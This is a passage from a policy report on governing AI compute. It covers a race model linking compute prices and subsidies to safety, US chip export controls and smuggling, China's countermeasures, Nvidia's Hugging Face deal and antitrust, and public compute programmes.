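A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of all the developers' performance. The winner receives 1 if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every developer d. If σ is the probability that nobody causes one, each developer tries to maximise:

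σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

When compute gets cheaper, developers buy more for both purposes. Doubling both multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ), so the effect depends on whether θ is larger or smaller than α/β. Here is the result for a developer that starts with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, with α and β both at 0.5:

| θ | Change in the odds of safety | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
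| 0.5 | up 19% | 91% |
| 1 | none | 90% |
| 2 | down 29% | 86% |

In equilibrium, too, a higher compute price makes AI safer among identical developers only if θ is above α/β. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which suggests that cheap compute might not make AI less safe. But polite refusals are weak evidence about how well developers can prevent a catastrophe.

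The model assumes that whoever sets the price wants safety and knows each developer's characteristics. In reality, Nvidia and the cloud companies set prices, and they want profit. They already favour some developers with discounts, investments and credit guarantees. A government could influence prices with taxes or subsidies, but it would know less about the developers than they know about themselves.

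A government can make a disaster as unlikely as it likes by giving a single developer a large enough subsidy. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can slow down and spend its subsidised compute on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because it intensifies the race without ending it. Even a large subsidy works only if the developer cares solely about winning, since one that also gained from having better AI sooner would still have a reason to hurry. The policy also deliberately creates a dominant developer, with all the dangers of concentrated power.

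Choosing whom to subsidise is also hard, because the best choice depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety gets as performance rises. When θ is high, subsidising the more productive developer is better than subsidising the weaker one, because a larger lead relieves the pressure on the leader. At the highest values of θ that Jensen and colleagues show, giving no subsidy is best. When θ is low, a larger lead mainly pushes the weaker developer to cut corners on safety, so subsidising the weaker one can be better.

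In the model, helping the most cautious developer reliably improves safety only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the two developers differ only slightly, helping the cautious one can reduce safety, because the reckless one responds by taking more risks. Helping the reckless developer may even be safer, since it can then take fewer risks while its cautious rival won't cut many corners to catch up.

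Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. In their model, developers also cannot enter or leave the market. The results are therefore a poor guide to choosing the right subsidy, though they still give good reason to distrust small ones.

### US export controls

So far, the United States has used its influence over the chip supply mainly to hold back China. In October 2022 it banned sales of the most useful AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricted the tools for making them. It tightened the rules a year later and has since relaxed some and tightened others.

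In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export office began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar older chips to China case by case, after previously refusing almost all of them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China, equivalent to about half the compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But the seller must also show that the exports would not delay any American order for its advanced chips, which would be hard for Nvidia to do during a shortage.

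Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad or put them in foreign data centres. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they had needed a licence since November 2023 to supply a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. This requirement did not clearly stop a Malaysian company, for example, from buying chips and renting them to a Chinese developer.

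Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already do this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. The commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere, CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports.

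The rule defines significant computing as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek said it trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 chips of similar speed, which is well above the limit. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese developer might still rent smaller amounts of computing from several unconnected sites. That would be of little use for a large training run but could support many experiments.

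The rule also formally removed most of a January 2025 plan to license AI chips worldwide, including its control on exporting the weights of some models. US policy now relies almost entirely on controlling hardware exports.

### What the controls have done

It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers, because nobody can observe how they would have done with free access to chips. China's small share of the world's compute and Moonshot's trouble serving all its subscribers suggest that the controls have had some effect. Yet Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind the closed models at release. The controls may have limited how many customers Chinese developers can serve more than they have limited the quality of their best models.

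Part of the explanation is that many restricted chips reached China anyway. The research company SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the ratio of H100e to gigawatts that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's data centres, that would be nearly 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese companies, which left out smuggled chips, was roughly one million. The comparison is rough because the restricted chips may be older and less efficient than OpenAI's.

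SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the November rule. That suggests rented chips were important to Chinese developers and that the rule is already having an effect. It is too early to know whether the rule will make their models worse.

Prosecutors have begun to pursue suspected smuggling. Euronews' *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) reported a criminal case on 8 December. Megaspeed had reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has proved the charge in court, but a case of this size suggests that knowing who first bought a chip is not enough to prevent its diversion.

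The model by Jensen and colleagues suggests that export controls could also make AI development less safe. The controls make compute more expensive for Chinese developers than for American ones, so they act much like a subsidy to the Americans. If Chinese developers fell too far behind to catch up, American developers could slow down without losing their lead. But if the gap is only a few months, Chinese developers may neglect safety to catch up, while American developers still feel pressure from a close rival.

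### China's response

The controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers they might not otherwise have. If a Chinese chip costs a third more to use than Nvidia's, few companies will choose it while they can buy either. Once they cannot buy Nvidia's, the Chinese manufacturer gets the orders it needs to improve. Sastry and colleagues report that a more advanced Chinese-made chip in Huawei's phones increased worries that the controls were speeding up China's independence in chipmaking. They also note the counterargument that China had been seeking this independence long before 2022.

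Allowing H200 sales could weaken this incentive, but the Chinese government can restore it. In 2025 officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules. Either way, American influence over the chip supply will decline as Chinese manufacturers improve. Using that influence now may make it decline sooner, but the US could lose the chance to use it by waiting too long.

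China has proposed its own controls, mainly on technology rather than chips. A draft of 16 October 2026 covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas but not to let foreigners use them through a website or programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

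If officials grant those licences sparingly, the price competition that Chinese open-weight models now provide would weaken. Strict licensing would do less to preserve a Chinese technical lead, because foreigners could still distil any model they could use online.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Governments can also use competition law to influence who controls the supply chain. Merger law lets them block or change a purchase before it happens, and conduct law lets them punish a powerful company for abusing its position.

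The most important merger case is Nvidia's September 2026 agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 and has promised to keep the site open.

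A merger of Nvidia and Hugging Face would not raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in either company's market, because Nvidia sells chips and Hugging Face distributes models. The index therefore does not measure the danger that Nvidia could make models on the site work best with its own chips, adding to the advantage it already has from CUDA. Hugging Face earns about $150 million a year, which Nvidia takes in every three hours, so Nvidia could give up all of that income to protect even a tiny part of its chip sales.

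On the other hand, Nvidia benefits when more people use open-weight models, because they need chips to run them. Developers could also move their files from Hugging Face to another site if Nvidia treated them badly. A binding condition that Hugging Face must support rival chips equally well might address the main worry without blocking the purchase, but someone would have to spend years checking for subtle favouritism.

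The department has also been investigating Nvidia's wider conduct for years, including whether it pressured buyers. *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that a similar French investigation was almost complete.

*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating Arm. Arm licenses the basic designs of central processors, the general-purpose chips that work alongside AI accelerators. It now also competes with some of its customers in data-centre chips, and it could give those customers worse terms or delay their access to new designs. The commission had a similar worry in 2021, when it sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a purchase Nvidia later abandoned.

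### Deals that merger rules miss

Many countries review a merger only if the companies' sales exceed certain thresholds. A company that gives most of its product away can fall below them even if it is important to an entire industry. The European Union's main test requires at least two of the companies to have sales there of more than €250 million each. Hugging Face's sales are far too low to meet this test, even though Nvidia is paying about 86 times its annual revenue.

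Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides AI chips among different tasks, was also below the threshold when Nvidia agreed to buy it in 2024. Italy asked the European Commission to review the purchase anyway. The Commission approved it, but Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review it. An EU court is due to give its ruling on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may be much less able to review purchases like that of Hugging Face. If Nvidia loses, companies buying small but important start-ups will find it harder to predict which deals regulators will review.

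A threshold based on the price of a deal would catch more of them. Germany and Austria already have one, and the United States relies mainly on price. Companies can sometimes avoid even this test by structuring a deal as something other than an acquisition. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license technology from the chipmaker Groq and hired its top executives. Stan reports that the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had arranged the deal this way to avoid a merger review.

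Foreign governments can use merger reviews to pursue their own interests. Arab News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026) reports that Nvidia testified it had accepted confidential Chinese conditions to win approval for a deal involving an Israeli company's technology. The conditions prevented Nvidia from moving technology from the Israeli company to the United States. A country can influence a chip company by controlling access to a large market, even if it supplies none of the company's essential inputs.

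### Suppliers beyond the reach of antitrust

American law can punish foreign companies that harm American customers. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, both Korean, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices. Akimitsu therefore slightly overstates the case in arguing that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated parts of the supply chain because they are in foreign or state hands.

Antitrust law cannot create a competitor to ASML. A monopoly is not in itself illegal, and no American court could realistically break up a Dutch company that won its market by building a better machine. A US court has even less power over gallium, since the Chinese government decides who may export it.

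Governments can use export controls on some of these suppliers to keep chips from a rival, but the controls don't create new suppliers. The United States claims authority over many foreign chips made with American technology, so it can restrict what TSMC sells. It also persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from sending its most advanced scanners to China.

Industrial policy can add a supplier, but at a high cost. According to Sastry and colleagues, the United States and the EU have each promised around $50 billion for chip manufacturing. Industrial policy may work better for minerals. Akimitsu finds that, for every mineral with reported reserves, deposits are less concentrated than refining. Refineries are also far easier to build than a rival to ASML.

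### Public compute and a public developer

A government that wants more participants in AI development can pay for their computing. The United States, Britain and the EU all do this for researchers. Governments can buy their own chips or give researchers credits to spend with a cloud company. Credits are quicker to provide, but Sastry and colleagues warn that they can strengthen the largest cloud companies.

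These programmes are far too small to support a frontier developer. In 2023 a US task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national AI research resource, or about $430 million a year. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026. To match that, a public developer would need around $20 billion a year for compute, plus salaries. During a chip shortage, it would also have to take supply from other buyers.

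In most of the race models, another competitor would make AI more dangerous, but a public developer might not behave like the others. It would not need the profits from winning, and it could publish its safety research and let outsiders inspect its models. But it may well join the race anyway, because a government worried about falling behind China might push it to go faster. A public developer would also give the state its own source of powerful AI, which could help a leader who wanted to seize power.

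A cheaper option is to use public compute for work that companies have little reason to do, such as testing their models independently or studying risks that affect everyone. This increases the number of people who can check the developers without creating another competitor. Gahntz also recommends attaching conditions to public spending on AI and making it easier for customers to change cloud providers. Those measures could help however the market develops, since chip and compute suppliers do well in all four of Gahntz's scenarios.

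### Breaking up a point of control

The two policies conflict. Competition law is meant to prevent one company from controlling an essential input, but that control is what makes compute easy to govern. If ten companies in different countries made scanners as good as ASML's, chips would probably be cheaper and no single supplier could dictate terms to developers. But a government that wanted to stop a reckless developer would then need all ten to cooperate.

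The conflict is less severe than it looks, because a government needs only one good point of control in the supply chain. If AMD, Google and Amazon took half of Nvidia's business, TSMC would probably still make most of the chips, using ASML's scanners, and officials could track the chips at TSMC. The government would lose almost no control by forbidding exclusive contracts like Nvidia's in Ohio or requiring Hugging Face to support every chip.

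More competition among chip designers would leave TSMC and ASML free to charge more, since neither would face a new rival. It would also leave a few governments with great power over everyone's access to AI. A government could use that power to enforce a common safety rule, or to favour loyal companies and deny chips to its critics. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting controls to very large amounts of compute, protecting privacy, and reviewing the rules regularly. These safeguards depend on courts and legislatures that can still overrule the officials in charge.
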